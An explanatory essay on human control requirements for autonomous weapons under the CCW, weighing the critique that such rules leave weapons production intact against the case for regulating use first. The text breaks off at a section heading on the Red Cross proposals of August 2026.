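# Human control requirements and the continued production of autonomous weapons

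## What a human control requirement asks for

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, states have argued about whether and how to regulate these weapons, mostly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Most proposals include a human control requirement, a rule that allows a weapon to be used only if humans play a specified role.

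Defenders of human control requirements argue that states can realistically agree to regulate human oversight, and that such a rule is worth having now and a base for stronger ones. Critics reply that a rule about use leaves production (the design, development, manufacture and stockpiling of the weapons) unchanged, and may even strengthen the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces, arms firms, investors and politicians with a shared interest in military spending. Some governments, including Russia's, want no new rule because they think international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is already sufficient. How much a control requirement can achieve depends on what it requires and of whom, and the best-known versions differ in what they require.

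### Autonomous weapons, drones and targeting software

Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in how a strike begins. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a person activates the weapon, and sensor readings that match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, then trigger the strike. The user therefore does not choose the particular object the weapon hits, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and the definition covers landmines and some of the guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

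The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts text on these weapons, used a close variant in its *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator sets the target parameters beforehand. States disagree about the word "identify". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that some states, such as India and Japan, want to keep it because the definition might otherwise include guided missiles. Most other states think "select" already covers it and fear that keeping it would make the definition too narrow.

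A remotely piloted drone falls outside all of these definitions, however far away its crew sits. By October 2012 British forces had used the Reaper drone to fire 293 Hellfire missiles and drop 52 laser-guided bombs in Afghanistan. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British NGO Article 36, quotes the UK government's answer to parliament that every use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew.

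The ICRC's definition also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a human formally decides on the attack. It leaves out autonomy that only steers a weapon or keeps it locked on to a target someone has already chosen.

Weapons with an override are harder to classify. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a common distinction between robots that use force under an operator who can override them and "human-out-of-the-loop" robots, which need no human input. A weapon with an override still falls in the ICRC's category of autonomous weapons, because an operator who can only cancel a strike has not selected the target. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time.

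### A hypothetical loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Real models vary a good deal, so suppose a firm sells a truck-launched one with a range of 40 kilometres and a flight time of 60 minutes. At a cruising speed of 120 kilometres an hour, it takes 20 minutes to reach full range, which leaves 40 minutes to search. It carries a camera, an infrared sensor and one warhead, and it destroys itself if it finds no target. Its software holds target profiles for tanks, self-propelled howitzers and vehicle-mounted radars. It has no profile for people, but the tanks it targets have crews inside.

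Before launch, the operator marks out a search area of up to 25 square kilometres, picks the profiles and sets a time limit. A software setting determines whether the munition then needs approval to strike. In approval mode, it sends back an image when it finds a match and waits for the operator to approve or reject the strike. In autonomous mode, which the firm advertises for places where jamming cuts the radio link, it strikes the first match without further approval. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes a similar sequence for groups of drones under one operator, who sets the search area, confirms what the drones have found and then authorises fire. These drones also rely more on autonomous functions as the airwaves become more contested.

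In autonomous mode, the munition is an autonomous weapon system under any of these definitions, while in approval mode its software serves as decision support. But the experts' draft, read literally, would cover the munition in both modes, because it covers a weapon that "can" work without the operator, and the munition still has that ability in approval mode.

### Meaningful human control

In March 2013 the British government assured parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Two years earlier the defence ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. The NGO Article 36 compared the two statements that April and found the policy confused. An unqualified promise of human control excludes very little, because somebody always sets the parameters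 of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

Article 36 attached three requirements to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require new thought about the target and its surroundings, Article 36 no longer considers the control meaningful.

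The same paper also addressed production, though later discussion of the phrase has tended to obscure this. Alongside the control requirement, Article 36 separately asked the government to tell arms firms that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with British policy and that they should not develop them. It expected new law to stigmatise the weapons, making even states outside a treaty less likely to build them. It also expected the law to give Britain a basis for stopping its own companies from financing, developing and selling them.

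In November 2013, Article 36 gave delegates an example of control that is not meaningful in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*: a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), derived the whole requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second, which repeats the button example, is that a human who presses the button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

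Those premises rule out the two extremes and leave everything between them open. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes knew this, and described "meaningful" as mainly a sign that the concept needed to be defined further, collectively. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff later recalled that Moyes had privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", meant to get states to discuss a binding prohibition. As the phrase spread, people also stopped specifying what humans should control. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that some speakers applied the phrase to whole weapon systems and others to the functions of selecting and engaging targets.

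Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to pin the idea down by looking at how militaries use weapons today. They arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

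Horowitz and Scharre's test case is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. They count this as meaningful control even though everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile. Roff takes a similarly broad view, defining control as processes and rules that humans set up and enforce. This does not require physical control of a weapon after its release, which nobody has ever had even with an arrow.

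On this understanding, an operator can have more control in the munition's autonomous mode than in its approval mode. An operator in approval mode who receives one blurred thermal image after another, and approves each within a couple of seconds, is in much the same position as the person with the fire button. An operator in autonomous mode who sends the munition for ten minutes into one square kilometre of desert, where scouts have just seen a column of enemy tanks and nothing else, might know a good deal more about what it will hit. Article 36 treated a small fixed area and a short time window as real means of control because they let a commander know what else the weapon could hit. The various authors would probably disagree about whether the launch alone is enough positive action.

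### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, emphasized what happens in the operator's mind. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines. The last column below shows how the scale applies to the hypothetical munition.

| Level | Division of labour | Sharkey's verdict | The munition |
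|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal | The operator studies the video, finds a howitzer and orders the strike |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a human chooses among them | Could be acceptable | Software marks five vehicles and the operator picks one |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable | Approval mode |
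| 4 | Software selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | The strike follows in 15 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 5 | Software selects the target and attacks | Unacceptable | Autonomous mode |

Only level 1 is adequate without qualification. Choosing a target from a list is adequate if the operator actually deliberates about each one, with enough time and few distractions. Sharkey is wary of ranked lists because people tend to take the top item.

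The reasoning rests on a distinction between fast, automatic thought and slow, deliberate thought. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt, invent a coherent story from fragments and ignore missing evidence. In Sharkey's example, an operator sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for a fighter, when a look around would show a wolf among the man's goats. Software that suggests a single target encourages this kind of thinking. The operator comes to trust the suggestion and stops looking for reasons against it, which is known as automation bias. A short veto window makes this worse. It also means that the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which Sharkey thinks undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. The example given is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war and killed three aircrew.

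At Sharkey's level 3, a program selects a target and waits for a human to approve it. Many people would picture this arrangement on hearing "human control", and it is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but Sharkey still rejects it. A strict control requirement can therefore rule out arrangements that a rule written only for autonomous weapons would not cover.

The standard is also demanding in other ways. Sharkey's necessary conditions include full awareness of the target area when the attack starts, the ability to react to changes since the planning stage, and a way to abort quickly. Horowitz and Scharre's pilot, firing at a dot on a radar screen, would struggle to meet them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep the scale, slightly modified, but propose that the level the law requires should vary by use. Their "if-then" rules would set it according to the mission, the place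 and the way the weapon performs its tasks.

### The law and the Geneva wording

International humanitarian law binds every party to an armed conflict, and three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take steps to spare civilians.

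An autonomous weapon changes when people have to make these judgements. On the ICRC's reading, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. For the munition at full range, that can mean 25 square kilometres and 40 minutes. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match the target profile of an older type of munition that homes in on engine heat.

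The CCW has 128 states parties and decides by consensus, so its members tend to choose wording that nobody will block. Support has grown there for a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law and limit the use of the rest. The experts settled on requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the human role varies with the circumstances of use. The December 2025 draft lists measures meant to secure it, including limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission. The draft does not specify a level on Sharkey's scale or require approval of each strike. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls for firmer limits,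 including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Article 36 (2025) complained that an earlier draft lacked a clear requirement for users to understand the weapon and its effects. The December draft partly addresses this with a provision under which states "should" ensure such understanding through testing and training.

The experts adopted a final text by consensus in September 2026, but in November the parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

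Part of the disagreement is about what kind of rule a human control requirement would be. According to Horowitz and Scharre, one school treats meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps armies obey existing law. Another treats it as a separate duty, so a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal because it lacked human control. On a related question, Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think humanitarian law already implicitly requires human judgement and control, whereas the United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply. Russia calls human control an important element in compliance, but its delegate told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that each state should decide what form it takes, which would mean that agreeing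 to the words "human control" commits a government to rather little.

### Four senses of "acceptable"

People on every side of the debate use the words "acceptable" and "unacceptable", usually without saying in what respect. For example, UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* records that the British government recognised in its 2022 policy that weapons which select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. "Unacceptable" could mean at least four things here.

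- Each strike is lawful: it satisfies distinction, proportionality and precautions.
- Each strike is morally permissible.
- Possessing the weapon is politically legitimate: the public and other states can reasonably accept that this state holds it.
- Building and selling the weapon is justified, given what else the money could do, who buys the weapon and whose interests the trade serves.

A lawful strike can still be wrong. Suppose the munition, on an operator's careful order, destroys a howitzer in an empty field. The strike is lawful, but it may be wrong if the operator's army is fighting a war of conquest, because humanitarian law binds aggressor and defender alike, regardless of who should be fighting. Another objection concerns the machine itself. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* asks whether the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience allow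 people to cede life-and-death decisions to computer-controlled processes at all, even if the computer hits only lawful targets.

Whether a state can legitimately possess these munitions has even less to do with how any attack is conducted. Ten thousand of them in a depot near a border may alarm the neighbouring state even if nobody ever launches one, and without attacks an operator has nothing to control. The firm that builds and sells them has the same factory, investors and order book whether the army it supplies always uses approval mode or switches it off on the first day.

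A control requirement most directly affects whether strikes are lawful, and perhaps whether they are moral, because it keeps a person answerable for each decision. Its effect on anything else is less clear. The broader versions also cover weapons development. Horowitz and Scharre include design and testing, and Roff and Moyes want developers to build control in from the start. But these provisions concern how to make a weapon controllable, and they don't limit how many controllable weapons a ministry can order. The incremental view and the structural critique disagree about whether a rule that secures lawful strikes also restrains possession and production, or makes both easier to defend. Governments that think existing law is enough mostly see no reason why a rule on the conduct of war should determine what a state may own or what its firms may make.

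## The case that control clauses leave weapons production intact

The people who make the structural critique, that human control requirements leave weapons production untouched or even strengthen it, have nothing against human control as such. They doubt that a rule for operators can do much about the factory, the order book or the decision to go to war. No single author sets out the whole argument, but pieced together from several of them it runs like this:

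1. A control requirement applies to the use of a weapon, so firms can keep building and selling it.
2. Production creates firms, budgets and military doctrine with an interest in more autonomy.
3. Those interests influence what governments accept as human control.
4. A weapon that meets the accepted standard gains legitimacy, which makes it easier to fund and sell.

The argument can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim, that a control requirement does nothing to reduce production, needs only the first step. The strong claim, that a control requirement helps production, also needs the point about legitimacy. A government that accepts only the weak claim can adopt a control requirement and look for another way to limit production. If the strong claim is true, the requirement itself has a drawback, and a government that wants fewer of these weapons might do better without it.

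### What WILPF and Suchman want

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) makes the most sweeping demands. In WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), Ray Acheson calls for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. Acheson also wants engineers, scientists and technology companies to pledge never to help develop them, and banks and pension funds to pledge not to invest. Such pledges would affect the labour and money that production depends on, which a rule for operators cannot do. People and institutions can also make these pledges without waiting for a consensus in Geneva.

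Acheson traces autonomous weapons to an arms race, and the arms race to a "global system of militarism and war profiteering". If this is right, banning one kind of weapon leaves the cause in place. Acheson therefore wants people to dismantle the structures of state violence as a whole.

Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to every military use of AI. "Governance is insufficient", Acheson writes, given the profits and power that developers seek, and the only responsible course is prohibition. The UN had asked for views on military AI outside autonomous weapons, so the remark does not directly address control requirements. But if commercial incentives make governance in general insufficient, they would presumably make control requirements insufficient too.

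Even so, WILPF supports requirements for human control but questions whether they are enough. The 2025 submission has a section on why humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force. Acheson argues that people can feel compassion and apply broad principles to a particular situation, and that software can do neither. In a 2018 statement to the Geneva experts, WILPF called for a binding ban as the only way to ensure that humans retain meaningful control over the critical functions of weapons. It also belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations whose *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) calls on states to adopt a treaty that ensures meaningful human control.

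The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2025), in *l/legal War*, makes a similar objection but draws a different conclusion. She told a CCW meeting in 2016 that nobody can translate the principle of distinction into code, because the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant and relies on people's judgement to apply that definition on the spot. She concluded that states should prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. She still thinks the call for meaningful human control is vital to limiting the further automation of war, but she objects that it leaves unchallenged the idea that commanders can rationally control warfare and does not address who decides to fight.

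Suchman's main example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. That year the translator Katharine Gun leaked a memo in which the US National Security Agency asked its British counterpart to monitor the private communications of UN delegates, to help win a Security Council resolution for the war. Neither the leak nor worldwide protests stopped the invasion. Even if an attentive, well-informed operator had controlled every weapon the invading forces used, the decision to invade would have been no more accountable. Suchman therefore wants to extend "meaningful human control" to democratic control over whether a country goes to war, and she asks whether it might include refusing to deploy a weapon in an illegal war.

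Suchman's proposal would apply to the decision to fight, which no rule about individual strikes does. Its effect on production is harder to predict. In the Iraq case, the public opposed a war its leaders wanted, but voters who fear an invasion may well choose to buy more munitions, and greater democratic control would then increase orders. Suchman pairs democratic control with disarmament and demilitarisation, but democratic control does not automatically lead to either.

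### Doubts about the human in human control

WILPF and Suchman mostly ask what lies beyond the operator's control, whereas the political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, asks whether operators of AI-enabled weapons can have that control at all. She argues that taking moral responsibility for a killing requires adequate knowledge, some ability to foresee the outcome, and a decision that is really one's own. A person in the chain of command can approve every strike without meeting any of these conditions.

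Schwarz identifies cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on operators. For the cognitive limits, she adopts Sharkey's account of automation bias and adds that training might not cure it, because engineers keep updating the software, so operators may never develop a reliable sense of when it fails.

The epistemic problem is that a system can reach the right answer for reasons no operator would guess. One of her examples is an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from dogs but relied on the background, since the wolves tended to stand on snow. She also compares a recommendation from software with an order from a commander. The operator probably knows something about the commander's training, preferences and biases, which helps in judging whether to challenge the order. The operator has much less information for judging an opaque model's recommendation.

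The simplest limit is on time. Armies want these systems because they are fast, and deliberation slows them down. The US Army's ATLAS programme, for example, aimed to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than manual methods. The software presents "objects of interest" and the operator chooses among them. This is level 2 on Sharkey's scale, which he does not rule out. Schwarz is less hopeful, because the software has largely made the morally important selection before the operator sees the list.

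Schwarz says she is "doubtful" that a morally adequate level of control is possible, which is weaker than saying it is impossible. She also grants that the legal concept can safeguard a minimum of human involvement. Much of her evidence comes from general psychology and from civilian technology, such as a fatal crash in a Tesla on autopilot. This evidence applies best to decisions that take seconds. An operator who has half an hour to study a stationary howitzer, with a second source confirming what it is, faces few of these pressures. Her argument matters to the structural critique, though it isn't directly about production, because it describes how a weapon could pass a control requirement without anyone meaningfully controlling it.

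John Williams (2021) argues in *Locating LAWS* that academics and diplomats have modelled the human in "meaningful human control" on an idealised, rational, rights-holding individual from Western thought, implicitly white and male. People in the poor and insecure places where armies are most likely to deploy autonomous weapons have the most experience of armed drones, yet participants in the debate take little account of what they know. As a result, they have no say in where armies deploy the weapons, how the weapons operate or what standards of accountability apply.

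Williams takes no position on whether the debate is neocolonial, which he considers a separate question. He identifies whose perspectives are missing but declines to predict what they would contribute, because finding out would take extensive research with the communities concerned. Those communities might want different rules. For example, if a munition circles a village for 40 minutes and then destroys itself over empty ground, an operator would see no harm done, but the villagers spent that time wondering whether it would dive and might reasonably want a rule about circling.

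### How well the steps hold up

The most secure part of the argument is its claim that a rule about use does not restrict production. Similarly, most countries have speed limits, but manufacturers still sell cars there that can go far faster than the highest limit.

"Untouched" is still a little too strong, because control proposals that cover design and testing could change what firms build. A rule about use can also reduce demand if it removes the main reason to buy a weapon. An army that wants the hypothetical loitering munition only for places where jamming cuts the radio link has little use for one that must wait for approval. The weak claim is more convincing about the number of weapons than about their features, and even the point about numbers depends on the controlled version remaining worth buying.

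The next claim is that production creates economic and military interests that resist regulation. In *Constraining militarism and controlling weapons*, Acheson (2021) cites a warning from Phil Twyford, then New Zealand's disarmament minister, that a failure to act could allow a new political economy to develop that ties the weapons to powerful economic and military interests. Acheson added that governments and their "military-industrial-tech complexes" would then resist global rules more strongly. Both were warning about inaction and arguing for new binding rules, so a critic who uses their warning against control requirements has to add that the same interests would grow under a rule that lets production continue. That seems likely enough, since firms would hire, invest and lobby in either case.

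Acheson's 2025 submission describes one firm that grew in this way. The American company Anduril started in 2017 with border security contracts, moved on to surveillance and attack drones, and then announced a factory that could eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year. A company in that position plainly wants to sell more weapons, but it is less clear whether it wants to remove the human. It could also earn money from control stations, secure radio links and operator training, which all sell better if every strike needs a person.

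The pressure for more autonomy comes at least as much from military competition as from the profit motive that WILPF emphasizes. Jamming cuts the link to the operator, and, as Schwarz points out, much of the appeal of AI-enabled weapons is acting faster than the enemy. Even if governments took the profit out of weapons production, their generals would still have these reasons to ask for the autonomous mode.

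The CCW conference of November 2026 offers some evidence on whether these interests shape what counts as control. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms-producing countries like the United States and Russia.

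The dispute at the conference was mainly about whether the rules would be binding, while the structural critique needs evidence about how the rules would define control. The dispute also does not show that arms production caused the opposition. Governments that expect to need these weapons have a reason both to build them and to resist rules about them, even before production begins. Russia's position that each state should decide what form human control takes is closer to what the critique predicts, since it would let each state set the standard its own weapons must meet.

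In another case, Schwarz recounts that when the ATLAS programme raised fears that the United States was developing lethal autonomous vehicles, the US Army began to emphasise teamwork between humans and machines. One of its engineers compared the software to "a second set of eyes" and an extra soldier in the tank. A critic could read this as the Army using the language of human control to describe a system it already wanted. It could also be read as a small success for the critics, because the Army had to say publicly that the machine could not fire by itself. Schwarz's account supports both readings, but neither is strong evidence of what arms firms did.

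The last claim, that meeting the standard confers legitimacy, separates the strong claim from the weak one. Suchman draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that the idea of a legal war relies on people being able to control the instruments of destruction. If so, every assurance that a human controls the weapons also makes the war look more acceptable. A minister who wants to buy ten thousand munitions can also tell parliament that they comply with the international standard on human control, which is easier than defending the purchase without that standard.

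However, the same standard stigmatizes any weapon that fails it, as Article 36 was counting on. The net effect depends on how many weapons pass. If states adopted something like Sharkey's level 1, the munition would fail in both modes and the firm would have to redesign it. If they adopted a loose version of "context-appropriate" control, a ministry could probably certify both modes and advertise the fact, giving the arms industry a useful endorsement at almost no cost.

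The strong claim depends mostly on whether armies and arms producers can weaken the standard, because a weaker control requirement is more likely to help production. It also depends on what would happen without a requirement. Governments that consider existing law sufficient would then call the munition lawful, which also gives it some legitimacy. To show that the requirement helped, a critic would need to find orders that ministries would not have placed without it. Neither Acheson nor Suchman offers such evidence.

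None of these authors uses the strong claim to reject control requirements, either. Schwarz, who doubts that real control over these systems is possible, said the outcome of the November conference "threatens human control and human life", according to Løvold. She would hardly object to a threat to human control if she thought the demand for such control mainly served the arms industry.

### The munition with perfect human control

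One way to test how much of the critique survives is to assume that control requirements are fully met. Suppose the firm deletes the munition's autonomous mode. An operator now watches the video for the whole flight, knows the area, has time to deliberate and orders every strike personally. The operator and the commander answer for the results, and a court can obtain all the records. Schwarz would doubt that anyone can meet this standard with AI-enabled software, so the test favors the case for control requirements.

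Perfect human control would address most of the concern that a machine will mistake a tractor for a tank, but it doesn't help when the people in control want to break the law. In a 2024 submission, Acheson warns that somebody could program an autonomous weapon to massacre a city or commit sexual violence, and points out that states and armed groups already order human soldiers to commit sexual violence. An operator under criminal orders could carefully aim the munition at people it is unlawful to attack.

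Acheson asks whether the commander, the programmer or the developer should be punished when an AI system kills civilians. With perfect control, responsibility for each strike would be clear, because an informed person chose it and someone else gave the orders. Suchman's question about who is responsible for starting the war would remain open, as it would in a war fought with rifles.

WILPF's dignity objection, in its 2018 statement, was that a weapon which uses algorithms to determine and engage targets reduces people to objects. If a person now looks at the target and decides, the complaint about algorithms is much weaker. WILPF conceded that any weapon may reduce people to objects, but said that autonomous weapons make violence more remote and abstract. Some of that remoteness and abstraction remains when the operator sits 40 kilometres away and sees the enemy in infrared, though the same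 is true of a Reaper drone crew.

WILPF argues that weapons which seem cheap and low-risk to the attacker make governments readier to use force, and that the people under attack bear the risk instead. Requiring human control leaves this objection almost intact, because it depends on the operator's distance from the danger, and an operator 40 kilometres away is about as safe however carefully they control the weapon.

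The best reply is that strict control makes the weapon more expensive to use because it takes more operator time. An operator who watches each flight for up to an hour can handle eight in an eight-hour shift, so using a depot of ten thousand munitions would take 1,250 shifts. If setting up an autonomous attack takes three minutes, the same operator can launch 160 in a shift and empty the depot in about 63 shifts. This twentyfold difference makes large attacks harder. A defender of the munition could add that it protects countries under invasion, since a cheap way to destroy the invader's howitzers makes invading more expensive. These are reasonable points, but an army can train 1,250 operators, and whether the munition mostly favours attack or defence has little to do with who approves the strike. WILPF asserts that armed drones have lowered the threshold for war but does not measure by how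 much.

**Arms racing.** The neighbour alarmed by ten thousand munitions near its border will probably order some of its own, since it can count trucks and launchers but can't see how conscientious the operators are. A shared control requirement could still remove one reason to race, the fear that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. But each side has to believe that the other will wait. The firm could restore the autonomous mode with a software update, and the neighbour would have no way of knowing, so the requirement can reduce that fear only as far as compliance can be verified.

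**Harm to poorer countries.** After a 2018 meeting of its African sections, WILPF reported the sections' view that rich countries would develop these weapons and test and deploy them in Africa, as they had done with armed drones. Even perfect human control would not change where the strikes land, and it would leave the attacker in control of the weapons, which is close to what Williams objects to. WILPF also worries about governments using the weapons against their own poor in policing, but the CCW's rules cover armed conflict and exclude riots and internal disturbances.

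But if human control halves the number of civilians killed by mistake, most of the lives saved will be those of people who live where the strikes land. Poorer countries are also unlikely to remain only targets. In a 2025 submission, Acheson states that countries of the Global South are not developing or using AI weapons, but also describes a venture between Anduril and India's Mahindra Group to build AI-enabled drones. A poor country could buy the munition to hold off a richer neighbour, but it could equally use it against a poorer neighbour or its own rebels. Wider access would therefore let more countries do harm without distributing that harm more fairly.

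**Profit from war.** The firm earns the same on each munition however carefully the customer uses it, and it might earn slightly more by selling control stations and training courses. The natural reply is that profit is not wrong in itself. Few people object when firms make money on body armour or mine clearance. If a country is right to defend itself, somebody has to make its weapons, and it is not wrong to pay them. There is still the worry that people who profit from weapons will use their political influence to push for larger budgets and longer wars. Testing this would take evidence about lobbying and procurement, which a thought experiment cannot provide.

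The objections that remain under a human control requirement have little to do with autonomy. People could also complain that remotely piloted drones make wars easier, drive arms races, harm poorer countries and generate profit, and could make some of these complaints about artillery. This helps the critics, because a rule about who selects the target was never likely to address these problems. But it also creates a difficulty for WILPF's proposed ban. If a firm deletes a munition's autonomous mode, the munition is no longer an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, so a treaty that banned only the production of autonomous weapons would let the firm keep making it in the same factory for the same customers. Acheson's wider demands, to end all military use of AI and to dismantle militarism itself, would deal with that, but it would be much harder to get any government to accept them.

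## The case for regulated human oversight as a first constraint

Campaigners against autonomous weapons once asked for roughly what WILPF still asks for. Human Rights Watch, which then coordinated the Stop Killer Robots coalition, reported in *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) that the coalition wanted a treaty "pre-emptively banning the development, production, and use" of fully autonomous weapons. By 2021 the coalition had narrowed its aim. Its guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), asked governments to ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems designed to target humans, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC's short paper for governments, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), likewise states, "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

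Defenders of the incremental view think the narrower aim is the right place to start. Armies already have these weapons, and governments that would never agree to stop making them might agree to limit how their forces use them. Such limits would leave some weapons with no lawful use and so with few buyers. Once a rule exists, campaigners can press governments to tighten it. These claims are all plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

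### Why start with use

Armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, as the ICRC points out. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack them without further action by an operator. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as an example of a battlefield where armies now deploy autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly warned that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

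But states can ban production of a weapon that armies already have in large numbers, as most did with anti-personnel landmines. The argument needs evidence about what armies would have to give up, and the ICRC's account of current practice provides some. Armies use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out, and many of the weapons stay in one place. A rule that held armies to this practice would make them give up little, whereas a production ban would take away the guns that protect ships from missiles. This practice is changing, though. The ICRC lists swarms, a wider choice of targets and offensive loitering munitions among current military interests, so armies may have to give up much more in five years than they would today to accept the same limit.

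The ICRC also argues that bans work best before armies field a weapon, as with blinding lasers. This is hard to reconcile with its warning that autonomous weapons "are here – and spreading fast". It responds, in effect, by proposing to ban the kinds that armies have used least (landmines aside) and regulate the kinds they already rely on.

Political support is encouraging up to a point. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August 2026. By early September, 76 states wanted to start negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Stop Killer Robots noted that supporters of an earlier paper tabled by Brazil included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. Those states would presumably not promise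 to stop making them.

These counts don't measure how many of these governments would also back a production ban. The public might back one. In Ipsos surveys from 2019 and 2020, cited by Stop Killer Robots, more than three in five people opposed developing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. But governments make the decisions in Geneva, and a few of them can block a rule that 70 parties want.

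A rule on the use of weapons could limit their production by limiting what states can buy. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, must check when they study, develop or buy a new weapon whether its use would be lawful. If the law rules out weapons that nobody can control, an honest review should stop the purchase, and firms have little reason to build weapons that no ministry may buy. The ICRC thinks existing law rules out some of these weapons. It considers the use of a system whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain "tantamount to blind firing". States disagree about what existing law requires, so an explicit rule would at least give reviewers in different countries the same test to apply.

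If this works, there should be weapons that firms cancelled or redesigned because armies could not lawfully use them. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a case that comes close. An early version of Brimstone, a British missile, worked only in an autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification, and the missile gained laser guidance that let a person select the target. A rule about use therefore changed a product, but the change improved the missile rather than ending it, and rules of engagement are instructions that a government can rewrite at will.

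The ICRC makes a similar concession about earlier treaties. It writes that bans on weapons aimed at people "have not hindered the development of similar technologies for anti-materiel purposes", such as anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC means this to reassure armies, but a critic could quote it too. The evidence so far suggests that a rule on use can push firms from one design to another, but it does not show that they would build less.

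The hope that states will tighten a weak rule later rests mostly on the example of landmines, which states restricted in 1980 and again in 1996 before most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. One success doesn't show how often weak rules grow stronger. Answering that would require counting the weapons treaties that were never strengthened and checking whether governments used them as a reason to consider the issue settled.

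### The Red Cross proposals of August 2026

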